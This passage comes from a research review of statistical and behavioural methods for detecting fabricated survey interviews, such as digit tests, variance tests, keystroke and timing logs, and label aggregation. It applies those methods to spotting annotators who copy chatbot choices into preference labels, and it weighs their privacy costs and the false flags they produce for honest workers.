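Interviewers B and C are weaker evidence for the indicators than they look, because the indicators helped to find them. Kosyakova and colleagues report that the survey organization caught A through its own checks. The researchers then calculated the indicators, noticed that B and C resembled A, and reported them. Follow-up checks supported the suspicion but also found that some of B and C's work was honest. Only A is therefore a fully independent test of the method. Any falsifier whose data looked normal would have escaped detection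 and would now count among the 95 honest interviewers.

The evidence against B and C goes beyond their scores. Their records looked normal at first. From about the 20th interview, B's respondents chose fewer and fewer extreme answers, and C's record changed in a similar way after about six interviews. Nobody whom B or C had supposedly interviewed after those points took part in the following year's survey.

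The answers were also odd. Most interviewers rated the German of about 10% of their respondents as very good, but the three falsifiers gave that rating to between 79% and 89% of theirs. Yet B recorded using translated texts for every question in 89% of interviews. In A's data, 80% of the refugees had jobs, compared with 11% in the honest interviews.

A's record has no such turning point. The share of extreme answers stayed level and varied less than in other interviewers' work, while the share of follow-up questions rose. A therefore seems to have put more work into the fabricated interviews over time. A test for declining effort alone would miss a fabricator like A.

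In the second year's data, the same methods flagged C again, along with a new interviewer, G, with 83 interviews. The survey's leaders agreed to leave both interviewers' data out of the official release. Kosyakova and colleagues mention follow-up checks only for the first year, so the case against G seems to have been mainly statistical. Schwanhäuser and colleagues, a later team that included three of the same four researchers, warn that removing suspect data without outside confirmation could itself cause serious bias.

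They also tried to rank the 32 indicators, though with only three falsifiers no such ranking can be at all precise. When they combined all the indicators in a formula that separates falsifiers from the rest as sharply as possible, interview length got the largest weight (−12.0), but the weight on length per question (+10.6) mostly offsets it, since the two measure nearly the same thing. Taken one at a time, heavy use of middle categories separated the groups best, followed by giving similar ratings to a whole series of questions. Interview length came sixth and Benford's law 14th.

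Twenty-seven of the indicators pointed in the expected direction and five did not, which is a rough check on the assumptions. All five exceptions came from the household interviews, which were short and asked about things a falsifier might easily know, such as accommodation. Indicators based on few questions may work less well, which would make them less useful for checking preference labels.

### Forty-four admitted fakes

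Walzenbach's data avoid the circularity and give a fairer picture of how fakes differ from real interviews, because response patterns played no part in finding the fakes. The data come from a German survey about fair pay, with 821 face-to-face interviews, most lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Postcards to respondents and records of interview times raised the first suspicions, and telephone calls and visits to the addresses followed. Interviewers then admitted to faking 44 interviews. Walzenbach warns that some of the other 777 may also be fake.

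The fabricated interviews came from ten areas, which Walzenbach assumes correspond to ten interviewers. Seven had invented all their interviews, and three had invented only one or two. Most had worked on only five to seven interviews, too few to score each interviewer reliably, so Walzenbach compared individual interviews instead.

| Measure | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at the bottom of a 0–6 scale | 14% | 5% |
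| Answers at the top of the scale | 20% | 8% |
| Answers of 4 on the scale | 17% | 28% |
| Interviews that skipped all 20 avoidable questions | 8% | 23% |
| Interviews with no open answers at all | 7% | 23% |
| Interviews with no missing answers | 37% | 50% |

Avoiding extreme answers was the strongest sign of falsification, and nine of the ten falsifiers did it. The difference in missing answers could be due to chance. The skipped questions were mostly about work. Falsifiers claimed that 27% of their respondents had never had a job, compared with 9.5% in real interviews. Each such claim let them skip 16 questions and avoid naming an occupation, which a supervisor could have checked with one phone call. Apart from the occupation question, open-ended answers did not help identify fakes, and those that falsifiers did write were about as long as real ones.

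A digit test based on Benford's law would have flagged honest and invented interviews alike. The survey asked for five amounts of money, such as the respondent's monthly income and the pay they would consider fair. The law predicts that 18% of the amounts begin with 2, but 32% of the real ones and 41% of the fake ones did, probably because many monthly incomes in Germany are between 2,000 and 3,000 euros.

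The survey also included a trap question, which asked respondents to name the European country with the most unequal incomes. In training, the organizers told the interviewers that the correct answer was Portugal, but that only experts knew this and ordinary respondents usually guessed an Eastern European country such as Poland or Romania. The information about respondents was false. A falsifier who believed it would name an Eastern European country.

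None of the 44 fabricated interviews named Portugal, but very few real ones did either, and the fabricated interviews named Eastern European countries no more often than the real ones. The question could therefore clear the few interviews that named Portugal, but it couldn't separate real from fabricated among the rest. It might have worked better if more real respondents had known the answer. The training would not have influenced a chatbot's answer, so an annotator who pasted a similar question into one would probably get the correct answer and avoid the trap. This is a guess, since nobody in the survey used a chatbot.

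Walzenbach fitted a model that predicts from the answers alone whether an interview is fake. For interviews with no extreme answers and no occupation, the predicted probability was 63% to 68%. If such an interview did name an occupation, the probability fell to 27%. Walzenbach flagged the 5% of interviews that the model rated most likely to be fake, and 22 of these 42 were. A random selection of 42 would have contained about two fakes, so the model would have made checking far more efficient. But it missed half of the fakes, and it would probably do worse in a new survey because Walzenbach fitted and tested it on the same interviews.

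### Two verdicts on the Socio-Economic Panel

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same households every year, so the next year's answers may contradict invented ones, or a new interviewer may find a different family at the address. The organizers also send respondents a thank-you letter and a small gift, and people who never gave an interview sometimes get in touch. Between 1984 and 2000, these checks exposed 184 fake interviews with individuals, about 0.6% of the total. Nearly all were from the first year of a new sample.

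Schraepler and Wagner (2003), in *Identification, Characteristics and Impact of Faked Interviews in Surveys*, tested whether Benford's law could have caught the falsifiers sooner. They took the first digits of the incomes, taxes, distances and similar amounts each interviewer had recorded, and calculated a chi-squared statistic for their fit to Benford's law. In the sample that began in 1998, two falsifiers had the worst fits, with statistics of about 50. Three others had recorded 15 digits or fewer, too few for a reliable test.

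However, some honest interviewers' data fit Benford's law almost as poorly. One, with 177 digits, had a statistic of 43.5, apparently because the respondents' incomes were unusually similar. Others with poor fits may have taken shortcuts without inventing anything. One recorded either a respondent's gross income or the net income, but never both, although the questionnaire required both. Schraepler and Wagner concluded that Benford's law might not be an efficient way to detect fakes, though it might help to monitor interview quality.

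Two years later the same two researchers, with two colleagues, were much more positive. Schäfer, Schräpler and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Identification of Faked and Fraudulent Interviews in the German SOEP*, ranked interviewers by how unlikely their digits were and added a test of variance. For each interviewer, the variance test adds up how far the answers to every question lie from the interviewer's own average for that question:

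$$T_i = \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left(Q_j(k)-\bar{Q}(k)\right)^2$$

$Q_j(k)$ is the answer to question $k$ in the interviewer's questionnaire $j$, and $\bar{Q}(k)$ is the average answer over that interviewer's questionnaires. The program then draws many random sets of questionnaires from the whole survey, each the same size as the interviewer's set. If almost none of these sets vary as little as the interviewer's, the interviewer goes to the top of the list. The calculation uses only the numbers, not their meanings, so a 5 for "I disagree" counts the same as a 5 for five years.

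| Sample | Interviewers | Known falsifiers | Ranks in the digit test | Ranks in the variance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 636 | 3 | 1 | 8, 10, 14 |
| 1998 | 150 | 5 | 1, 4, 7 | joint 1, 8, 17 |

The ranks are the falsifiers' positions among the 30 most suspicious interviewers. According to the abstract, both methods identified every known falsifier, but the digit test's list for 1984 contains only one of the three. The claim in the paper's discussion is "almost all". The honest interviewer with 177 digits appears to be fifth on the 1998 digit list.

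The two papers report similar results, so their disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. To catch all three of the 1984 falsifiers with the variance test, the organizers would have had to investigate 14 people, 11 of whom were not known to have done anything wrong. Using the test to choose whose respondents to telephone takes little effort, but it is far too inaccurate for deciding whom to dismiss. The falsifier who ranked fourth in the 1998 digit test, and tied for first in variance, invented interviews for a second year before anyone noticed. Either ranking could have exposed this person at least a year earlier.

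The variance test works because falsifiers imagine people who are too similar to one another. In 1998, real respondents rated their satisfaction with life on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers had a variance of 3.0. The fabricated answers had a variance of 0.4 and a higher average. Schraepler and Wagner found lower variance in the fabricated answers for all but one of the satisfaction questions.

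Because one interviewer cheated for two years, the invented respondents' opinions could be compared between years. Respondents' satisfaction scores in the two years had an average correlation of 0.42 for a typical interviewer in that sample, but only 0.08 for the falsifier. The invented respondents kept the same sex and year of birth, so the falsifier seems to have remembered the facts that someone might check and made up new opinions each time.

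### Machine learning and a change of survey

All of these tests rely on assumptions about how falsifiers behave, whereas supervised machine learning can learn the pattern from confirmed fakes. Schwanhäuser compared 14 algorithms, including regression models, decision trees and neural networks, on data from the refugee survey and from a 2011 experiment at the University of Giessen. In the experiment, 78 students conducted 710 real interviews and then invented 710 more from brief descriptions of real respondents. The three students whose fakes were hardest to detect won a prize.

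The algorithms, especially those based on decision trees, detected fakes very well when they were trained on other fakes from the same survey. In the student data, they also did well when the test fakes came from students whose work was not in the training data. But every algorithm did badly when trained on the students' fakes and tested on the refugee survey. Schwanhäuser concludes that choosing at random which interviewers to check would have worked just as well.

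The good result within the refugee survey is weak evidence, because an algorithm could score well by learning to recognize Interviewer A. This interviewer delivered 82% of the interviews that counted as fake, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and test data. Only the student data could show whether an algorithm recognizes a new falsifier, because the refugee survey had too few falsifiers.

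The two groups of falsifiers also behaved differently. In the refugee survey, a preference for the first options on a list distinguished fakes better than any other indicator. Among the students, that indicator and the ones for rounding and missing answers pointed slightly the other way. Choosing the middle of the scale also worked well as an indicator in the refugee survey, but among the students it was barely more informative than a random number. The students knew the purpose of the study and were competing to produce realistic answers, while the interviewers in the refugee survey wanted to get paid for work they hadn't done.

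Schwanhäuser also cites a more encouraging 2013 experiment, in which Birnbaum and colleagues used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to look for fabricated data in a mobile phone survey. The method performed very well even when the interviewers knew exactly how the checks worked.

In 2023, Olbrich and colleagues applied multilevel models to interviewer fraud. Such a model estimates a separate effect for each interviewer and gives less weight to estimates based on few interviews. In principle, that addresses the false alarms in the refugee survey, where interviewers who had done only one or two interviews had the highest scores.

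A vendor that trains a detector on one project's confirmed cheats should expect it to work on that project, but test it again before using it on another, because the tasks, the instructions and the tools for cheating can all change. For example, there is no reason to expect a detector trained on people who clicked at random to catch people who use chatbots.

### The same patterns in preference labels

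None of these studies examined preference labels, so the comparisons below are inferences from how labelling works, not findings.

| Survey indicator | Equivalent in labels | Clicking without reading | Copying a chatbot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | The same strength of preference every time | Likely with a fixed habit, unlikely with random clicks | Likely if the annotator asks only which response is better |
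| Middle of the scale | Ties or "slightly better" | Possible, as a safe choice | Probably rarer than average |
| First options | Choosing the first response too often | Likely | Slight at most |
| Skipped open answers | Missing or very short comments | Likely | Unlikely |

The survey test for low variance would fail on labels, because every pair of responses is a different question and the better response may come first or second. On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, an honest annotator who always finds the difference slight gives −1 about half of the time and 1 the other half, a variance of 1. Someone who picks all six scores equally often at random has a variance of 4.7, so a rule that treats low variance as suspicious would flag the honest annotator rather than the random one.

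Variance is a more useful measure when it is calculated from the scores without their signs. Suppose an annotator asks a chatbot which response is better and enters −2 or 2 depending on the answer. The signed scores have a variance of 4, which looks normal, but the strength of preference never changes. An honest annotator would normally find some differences large and others small. The strength would also vary if a dishonest annotator asked the chatbot for a score on the project's own scale or chose the strength at random, so this measure would not detect either method.

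**Middle of the scale.** Interviewers who fabricate answers choose the middle because it seldom contradicts anything. An annotator who clicks without reading might similarly choose "slightly better" because a mild rating is never far from a colleague's. An annotator who uses a chatbot has less reason to be cautious and, as noted earlier, may well submit fewer ties than honest colleagues. If so, a vendor that checks only for too many middle scores would rate chatbot users as more trustworthy than honest annotators.

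How often someone chooses the first option is a better indicator of fabrication in labels than in interviews, provided that the vendor randomizes the order of the two responses. Out of 200 labels, a careful annotator should then choose the first response about 100 times, and between 86 and 114 times in about 95% of cases. An annotator who reads half of the pairs and clicks the first response for the rest would choose it about 150 times, far too many to be luck.

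Chatbots can favour one position too, but the effect may be small. If a chatbot chooses the first response 55% of the time, a labeller who uses it will do so about 110 times out of 200, well within the normal range. The vendor would need nearly 400 labels before the typical result fell outside that range. Some honest people probably lean slightly towards the first response too.

**Skipped comments.** Falsifying interviewers have a reason to skip comments because typing takes effort. An annotator with a chatbot can submit a fluent explanation with every label without that effort, so missing or very short comments point to a careless clicker or a terse but honest worker. Walzenbach found that even among human falsifiers, open answers were a poor guide unless someone could easily check them.

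A change over time may be more useful than any of these patterns, because the vendor can compare the annotator with their own earlier work. If someone who used the whole scale for 300 labels suddenly gives only −2 and 2, they may have started using a chatbot, much as B and C started inventing interviews partway through. New instructions or a new type of task could have the same effect, so the vendor should check whether colleagues changed at the same time. Someone who used a chatbot from the first day would have no honest period for comparison.

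Adding up the indicators as Schwanhäuser and colleagues did would also require deciding in advance which direction is suspicious for each one. A chatbot user who gets 2 points for never varying the strength of preference, but loses 2 for writing unusually full comments, would score zero, which is average. Cluster analysis does not need a direction, so it might put chatbot users in a group of their own, but the vendor would still have to work out what that group had in common. Schwanhäuser and colleagues also warn that cluster analysis may fail when most interviewers are falsifiers, and the same would apply if most annotators used chatbots.

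## Timing, keystrokes and other records of how the work was done

An annotator who copies a chatbot's choices may submit labels that look ordinary, but they still have to get the two responses into the chatbot, and labelling software can log some of that activity. Survey researchers call such logs paradata, meaning data about how someone did the work rather than the answers they recorded. Paradata can be as simple as the length of an interview or as detailed as a list of every key the interviewer pressed.

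### What each record captures

| Record | What it measures | What looks suspicious | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time from opening a task to submitting it | Finishing faster than anyone could read | One response is obviously bad |
| Time per item | Time on each question or screen | Equal time on easy and hard items | Long practice |
| Gaps between tasks | Time from one submission to the next task | Large batches at odd hours | Work done on paper and entered later |
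| Keystrokes | Number and rhythm of keys pressed | A long comment from ten keystrokes | Dictation software |
| Pasting | Text inserted from the clipboard | A whole comment arriving at once | A draft written in a word processor |
| Window switching | Time spent outside the task page | Leaving the page before every answer | Looking up a fact |
| Location | GPS coordinates or internet address | Several accounts in one place | A shared home or office |

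None of these records proves that an annotator used a chatbot. A log of window switching shows that an annotator left the page, but not where they went. NVIDIA allowed annotators to use search engines, so an honest annotator who looked up the winner of Euro 2024 would have left the page too.

Requiring two suspicious signs at once produces fewer false flags. *Online46*, a study of online cognitive tests for people born in Britain in 1946, tested memory for increasingly long strings of digits. A few participants wrote the digits down in another browser window. The researchers flagged people as possible cheats if they were in the top 10% for both time spent outside the page and accuracy. If those two measures were unrelated among honest people, the rule would still flag about 1% of a group with no cheats. Preference labels are harder to check this way because an ordinary label has no accuracy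 score.

### Real and invented interviews on a phone

*Algorithmic Approaches to Detecting Interviewer Fabrication in Surveys* (Birnbaum, 2012) tested whether interface logs could expose fabricators who were trying to avoid detection. Twenty-eight University of Washington students used a phone app to interview 256 other students about their study habits. They also invented 448 interviews in the laboratory, in three rounds. In the first, Birnbaum told them only to pretend to interview someone. In the second, they learned that an algorithm would try to identify their fakes and that the most realistic ones could earn them $10. Before the third, each student received an email with three clues about their own behavior, such as that they spent less time on each question when inventing answers.

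The app logged every answer selection, text edit, scroll and move between questions. Birnbaum turned each log into 641 measures and trained algorithms to separate real interviews from fakes. The table compares the accuracy of a random forest with that of calling every interview real.

| Interviewers | Full log | Log without timing | Answers only | Calling everything real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the purpose | 92% | 82% | 80% | 66% |
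| Aware and offered a reward | 89% | 70% | 64% | 59% |
| Given personal clues | 87% | 75% | 63% | 63% |

By the third round, this algorithm learned nothing useful from the answers alone, but the full log was still nearly as informative as in the first round. The published paper, *Using behavioral data to identify interviewer fabrication in surveys* (2013), reports similar figures, with up to 96% accuracy overall and 86% when interviewers knew how the method worked and had a reason to evade it.

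The delay between a question appearing and the interviewer's first entry was one of the most informative measures, and it was shorter in invented interviews. Questions that took some thought, such as how many hours the respondent studied, distinguished real interviews from invented ones better than easy questions did. Total interview length is a cruder measure, and it ranked only sixth among the indicators in the German refugee survey.

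The interviewers acted on the clues in their emails, and 71 of the 84 habits mentioned there changed in the direction that would make the fakes look more real. One interviewer, whose clues included answering too quickly, switched a single answer between "yes", "no" and "maybe" 13 times in a row. Birnbaum speculates that this was done to use up time. It replaced one odd pattern with another, which suggests that it is hard to fake several kinds of behaviour at once.

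The results would probably be worse in practice. In the third round, the algorithm caught 22 of 28 fakes and wrongly flagged four of 47 real interviews. If only 5% of interviews were fake, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong at the same error rates. Birnbaum also trained the algorithm on other real and fake interviews by the same people, which a vendor will rarely have. An interviewer who invents answers saves the time it takes to read questions aloud and wait for replies. Labelling involves no conversation, so honest and fake work are likely to differ less in timing.

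Survey organizations use similar records in the field. *A System for Detecting Interviewer Falsification* (Murphy, Baxter and colleagues, 2004) describes checks added to a large American survey of drug use. The survey's managers worried that a careful falsifier who knew about the existing checks could avoid them, so analysts began to look for unusual timings on questions that require the interviewer and respondent to interact, and for recorded answers that were unlikely given the people on the interviewer's list. A suspicious pattern leads to verification of all the interviewer's work, verification in person, or both.

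Paradata can also help an organization decide which interviews to check. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a study of the Current Population Survey, the main American employment survey, that predicted falsification partly from interview length and the interviewer's experience. Choosing interviews by predicted risk would have found 1.7 to 2.3 times as many falsified cases as the survey's usual selection.

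Other field records require an in-person interview. Some organizations compare a phone's GPS coordinates with the interviewer's assigned address, and can warn an interviewer who starts too far away. *The Audio Check* describes a smartphone survey in Nigeria in which the phones recorded surveyors reading questions aloud. The recordings exposed wholesale fabrication in 14% of the surveys. An annotator has no address to visit and reads silently, so a vendor's nearest equivalent is a screen recording.

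### Comments that nobody typed

Where a project requires written justifications, keystroke records can show whether the annotator typed them. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* tested this on 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. All three studies included measures to deter cheating. A script in the survey page counted keystrokes, detected pasting, and flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer.

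The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the finished answer to decide whether that person could have typed it. This step matters because people also paste for innocent reasons. Someone who pastes a phrase from the question and types the rest would be flagged, but their keystrokes would account for nearly all of the answer. If someone submits 400 characters after pressing 12 keys, they can't have typed most of the answer.

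The comparison confirmed that about 9% of participants, or roughly 84 people, had submitted text that came from somewhere else. The source may have been a chatbot, but the study doesn't rule out other kinds of outsourcing. These participants outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, which is consistent with outside help. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, possibly because they connected through proxies.

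The confirmed group's questionnaire answers were also less internally consistent. Questionnaires usually ask about the same trait several times in different words, and a careful person's answers tend to agree. The confirmed group may therefore have clicked through the rating scales carelessly while submitting polished prose, as some of Xu and Malkin's participants seem to have done. So an annotator's pasted comment may be a reason to doubt the label beside it, even though the paste log contains no direct evidence about the label.

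In simulations, this much undetected cheating reduced observed effects by 10% and increased the required sample size by up to 30%. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an effect 10% smaller needs $1/0.9^2 \approx 1.23$ times as many people. A study that needed 400 participants would then need about 494, or 520 at the upper estimate. Random labels raise a buyer's costs for the same reason.

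The 9% figure comes with no estimate of how many honest people the two steps would wrongly confirm. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* provides one for a related test, which looked for too few keystrokes, unusually fast or even typing, and odd patterns of pasting. It flagged none of 211 people who took the survey in person. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.4% with that sample size, and people at home may paste more than people in a room with a research assistant. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents the test flagged ranged from 1.5% on Prolific to 37%. The Prolific rate is well below the 9% in the keystroke study, but this test was designed to find AI agents and may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

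In an experiment published by Appen, a company that sells annotation, two of its data scientists asked the company's crowd workers to write with no help, with search engines, and with AI tools. The median "keypress proportion" was 0.918 for unaided writing and 0.374 for writing with AI. Workers using AI also deleted less and moved the mouse outside the window more. Those using search engines typed and deleted at rates between those for unaided writing and writing with AI.

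Appen's evidence concerns a service it sells, and the company calls the findings preliminary. Its summary doesn't give the number of workers or the share of honest workers that a cutoff would flag. The workers had permission to use AI, so they had no reason to hide it. The results for search engines are also a warning, because on a project like NVIDIA's an honest annotator who checks facts may look a little like a chatbot user.

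A simple keystroke count can't catch someone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Blocking paste, which reduced LLM use in the 2023 Prolific experiments, may push some people towards retyping. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, built a dataset for this problem from 69 people who wrote their own answers, paraphrased ChatGPT's, and copied ChatGPT's out. People tend to pause and revise when composing a sentence and to type more steadily when copying one. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, look for copy-typing in the Duolingo English Test and pass what they find to human proctors. A preference task involves far less typing than an English test. A 20-word justification takes about 120 keystrokes, so a vendor would probably have to combine many of a person's comments to measure their typing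 rhythm.

Even clear evidence that an annotator copied the comment doesn't show where the judgment came from, because some annotators may use a chatbot only for the wording. Rilla and colleagues distinguish this partial use from handing over the whole task, but both leave the same paste record.

### When the task is one click

If an annotator leaves no comment, a vendor can still compare the time they spent with the amount of text. For example, reading two 450-word responses at 240 words a minute would take 3.75 minutes, but a conscientious annotator may not need to read both in full.

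| What the annotator does | Time |
|---|---|
| Reads both responses in full | 3 min 45 s |
| Reads one in full and skims the other at 600 words a minute | 2 min 38 s |
| Skims both | 1 min 30 s |
| Finds a decisive mistake in the first 100 words of one, after reading 100 words of each | 50 s |
| Pastes both into a chatbot and enters its choice | perhaps 40 s |
| Clicks without reading | 3 s |

A cutoff of 3 minutes 45 seconds would flag everyone who skims. A cutoff of ten seconds would catch the annotator who reads nothing but miss the one who uses a chatbot. To catch the chatbot user, the vendor needs a cutoff above 40 seconds, which is very close to the time an honest annotator takes after spotting an early mistake. Actual times vary by much more than ten seconds, so the vendor can't tell the chatbot user from the honest annotator by their time on a single pair.

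Over many pairs, a vendor could test whether an annotator takes longer when there is more to read. If $w$ is the number of words in a pair and $t$ is the time in seconds, a simple model is

$$t = a + b\,w,$$

where $a$ is the fixed time per task and $b$ is the extra time per word. Reading in full at 240 words a minute gives a $b$ of 0.25, and skimming at 600 words a minute gives 0.1. Clicking without reading gives zero. Pasting into a chatbot gives something close to zero, because copying 1,500 words takes little longer than copying 300.

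Suppose an annotator's times scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the lengths of the pairs have a standard deviation of 400 words. With 25 labels, the standard error of $b$ is about $60/(400\sqrt{25}) = 0.03$, so even the skimmer's 0.1 is more than three standard errors above zero. Twenty-five labels is about the average in NVIDIA's published data, and too few for most tests of the labels themselves. An annotator who doesn't read the pairs can't pass the test by waiting an extra minute before every click, because that changes $a$ and leaves $b$ at zero.

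However, the calculation depends on the scatter being 60 seconds. Annotators answer the phone or make tea with the page open, and if the scatter is 150 seconds, the skimmer's $b$ is barely more than one standard error above zero. A vendor could limit this problem by ignoring time when the page is inactive, but that would also exclude time spent reading without touching the mouse. An honest annotator who usually decides from the opening lines will also have a low $b$, as the skimmer does.

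An annotator who never scrolls can't have read the end of responses that don't fit on the screen. Someone who copies the responses into a chatbot may not scroll either, because a keyboard shortcut can select the whole page. But a large monitor may show everything at once, and an annotator can scroll to the bottom in a second without reading. In Birnbaum's first round, the interviewers scrolled less when they were faking, but by the third round that difference had disappeared.

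More complex timing patterns are easy to over-interpret. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, based partly on the distribution of response times and how each one related to earlier ones. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept that another researcher, Chetverikov, convincingly showed that these markers were not enough to establish that bots were present. A vendor that dismissed an annotator for unusual response times could easily make the same mistake.

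Automated agents can weaken all of these behavioural records, because software can produce clicks, scrolling and typing without any person reading the task.

### Annotators who were no faster with an LLM's help

Speed tests assume that people who rely on an LLM finish sooner. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment with deliberate machine suggestions, found that they didn't. It involved 350 annotators by the published count (an earlier version gives 410), who marked the themes in passages from community conversations in New York and Boston. For example, they had to decide whether a speaker was expressing mistrust of vaccines. The earlier version gives these average times:

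| Passages | Suggestions shown | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54 |
| New York | GPT-4's, as text | 78 |
| New York | GPT-4's, as text marked as AI | 79 |
| New York | GPT-4's, already highlighted | 66 |
| New York | Llama's, as text | 91 |
| Boston | None | 72 |
| Boston | GPT-4's, as text | 84 |

Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some or all of the added time. Even so, a vendor checking for fast workers would have flagged more of the people who worked without suggestions.

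The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the New York passages when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five chose 38% of GPT-4's themes when the suggestions were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they saw none. Majorities applied one theme, that a speaker based vaccine decisions on data, to four of the 200 passages without suggestions and to 19 when they saw the suggestions as text.

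GPT-4 looked better than it was when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A test of attention wouldn't have exposed the suggestions' influence either. Annotators got about 12% of basic comprehension checks wrong, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Most groups with suggestions also felt more confident. So an annotator can take their time, understand the task and still end up largely agreeing with a machine.

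People who secretly consult a chatbot may behave differently from these annotators, who received the suggestions on the page. A secret user has to copy the text and wait for a reply, but probably wants to save time overall. The studies of crowd workers described earlier have conflicting results on whether LLM users are faster, so a vendor can't be sure whether to look for unusually fast or unusually slow work, and many chatbot users may work at an ordinary speed.

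### Privacy and the cost to honest workers

Logging collects information about every annotator to find the few who submit fabricated or machine-written labels. A keystroke log can include sentences that someone deleted or a password typed into the wrong box. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that such logs should record only patterns of input, such as typing versus pasting, and never sensitive information. Those patterns would be enough for the automatic flag in the Prolific keystroke study, but the manual comparison would be harder, because checking whether someone typed an answer may require knowing which keys they pressed.

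Typing rhythm can also help identify a person. Niu and colleagues use keystroke and mouse behaviour to find cheating rings as well as copy-typing, so the same data might let a company link accounts that a worker had good reason to keep separate. Appen asked workers in its experiment to record their screens, and a recording made on a home computer could capture private messages. Location records can reveal where someone lives.

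Workers don't necessarily object to monitoring. In their review, DeMatteis and colleagues cite an early trial of audio recording in which about 87% of interviewers were positive or neutral about its use to detect falsification. But those recordings covered conversations that were part of the job, and interviewers may have been reluctant to complain when asked. DeMatteis and colleagues also note that little research has measured whether monitoring deters falsification, so it is hard to say what a vendor gains from the intrusion.

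Honest people can leave suspicious logs. Three of Birnbaum's interviewers had recorded eight interviews on paper and entered them into the phone later. The interviews were real, but Birnbaum excluded them from the analysis because the logs captured only the quick data entry.

This can happen on every task for people who use assistive software. Dictation produces long comments with almost no keystrokes. A screen reader, which reads text aloud for blind users, may let someone hear a whole response without scrolling or moving the mouse, and experienced users often listen at high speed. Word prediction inserts several letters at a time. People with dyslexia may read slowly, or paste comments from a program that checks their spelling.

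A keystroke count will flag annotators who dictate week after week, and the vendor may take the repeated flags as stronger evidence. By contrast, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators at random each week will flag only about one in 400 two weeks running. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000 with 20 people who dictate and 20 who paste from chatbots, a keystroke count would flag all 40 alike, however long it ran.

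Better rules can prevent some false flags. The typing test with no false positives among 211 people was designed to allow for autocomplete, and a vendor could do the same for dictation and screen readers. Some cheats would then escape detection too, because a chatbot's text can be entered through the same software. Annotators could declare their software in advance, but some would have to disclose a disability. They could also explain a flag afterwards if the vendor told them what had caused it. On OpenAI's projects, reviewers must not tell colleagues why they suspect AI, so an annotator who dictates might never learn that the dictation needed explaining.

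## Detecting machine-written labels from the labels alone

A vendor without activity logs it trusts can still compare its labels with an LLM's choices on the same pairs of responses. An annotator whose labels match the LLM's isn't necessarily cheating, because honest people often choose the same response as an LLM. Researchers have proposed two better ways to use LLM labels. A vendor can check whether annotators agree about anything that the LLM missed, or train software to recognize which features of a response affect an LLM's choice more than a person's.

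### Why agreement favours chatbot users

Many quality checks reward annotators for agreeing with their colleagues. Suppose honest annotators independently choose the more popular of two responses 75% of the time, while a chatbot chooses it only 70% of the time but gives the same answer to everyone who consults it. Two honest annotators then agree on 62.5% of pairs, an honest annotator and a chatbot user agree on 60%, and two chatbot users agree on all of them.

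If 20% of the workforce uses the chatbot, an honest annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 62% of the time, and a chatbot user does so 68% of the time. Chatbot users have the higher agreement rate once they make up about 6% of the workforce. A vendor that dismissed the annotators with the lowest agreement would mostly dismiss honest ones.

The Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, is a more careful way to score annotators when nobody knows the right answers. It gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they choose the first response when the second is better. A program estimates the error rates and the right answers together. It uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then compares every annotator's labels with those answers to update the error rates, and repeats both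 steps until the estimates settle.

In the example above, suppose five annotators label every pair and two of them use the chatbot. The program starts by treating the majority vote as the right answer. Here "accuracy" means how often an annotator chooses the more popular response.

| Annotator | Actual accuracy | Estimate after one round | Estimate after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (three people) | 75% | 74% | about 60% |
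| Chatbot user (two people) | 70% | 86% | nearly 100% |

After one round, the two chatbot users outweigh the three honest annotators combined. From then on, the model treats the chatbot's choice as correct and scores the honest annotators by how often they agree with it.

The model goes wrong because it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that when judges tend to make the same mistakes, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors no matter how many judges it has. In their tests of six LLM judges on three tasks, a weighted vote that assumed independence was right 82%, 72% and 61% of the time, while a model that allowed for dependence was right 90%, 79% and 68% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the Dawid-Skene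 model and a similar method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the LLM judges lost by making the same mistakes. Those nine LLMs were equivalent to about two independent judges, while the same calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, depending on the task.

The Dawid-Skene model does much better if chatbot users rarely label the same pair. With one chatbot user among the five annotators, its estimates of everyone's accuracy would be about right. But an accuracy of 70% is little reason to suspect an annotator whose colleagues are at 75%.

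LLMs don't agree with one another perfectly, and how far they differ from people depends on the task. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) had 14 LLMs choose between answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Kappa was 0.445 between LLMs and 0.128 between LLMs and people. The paper also compared five LLMs' ratings with three people's on a second set of questions. On two subjective scales, the correlation between an LLM and a person was 58% and 66% of the correlation between two people. On a scale that measured whether an answer met checkable requirements, it was 88%. Agreement scores are therefore likely to mislead a vendor most on subjective comparisons, where a buyer most needs people.

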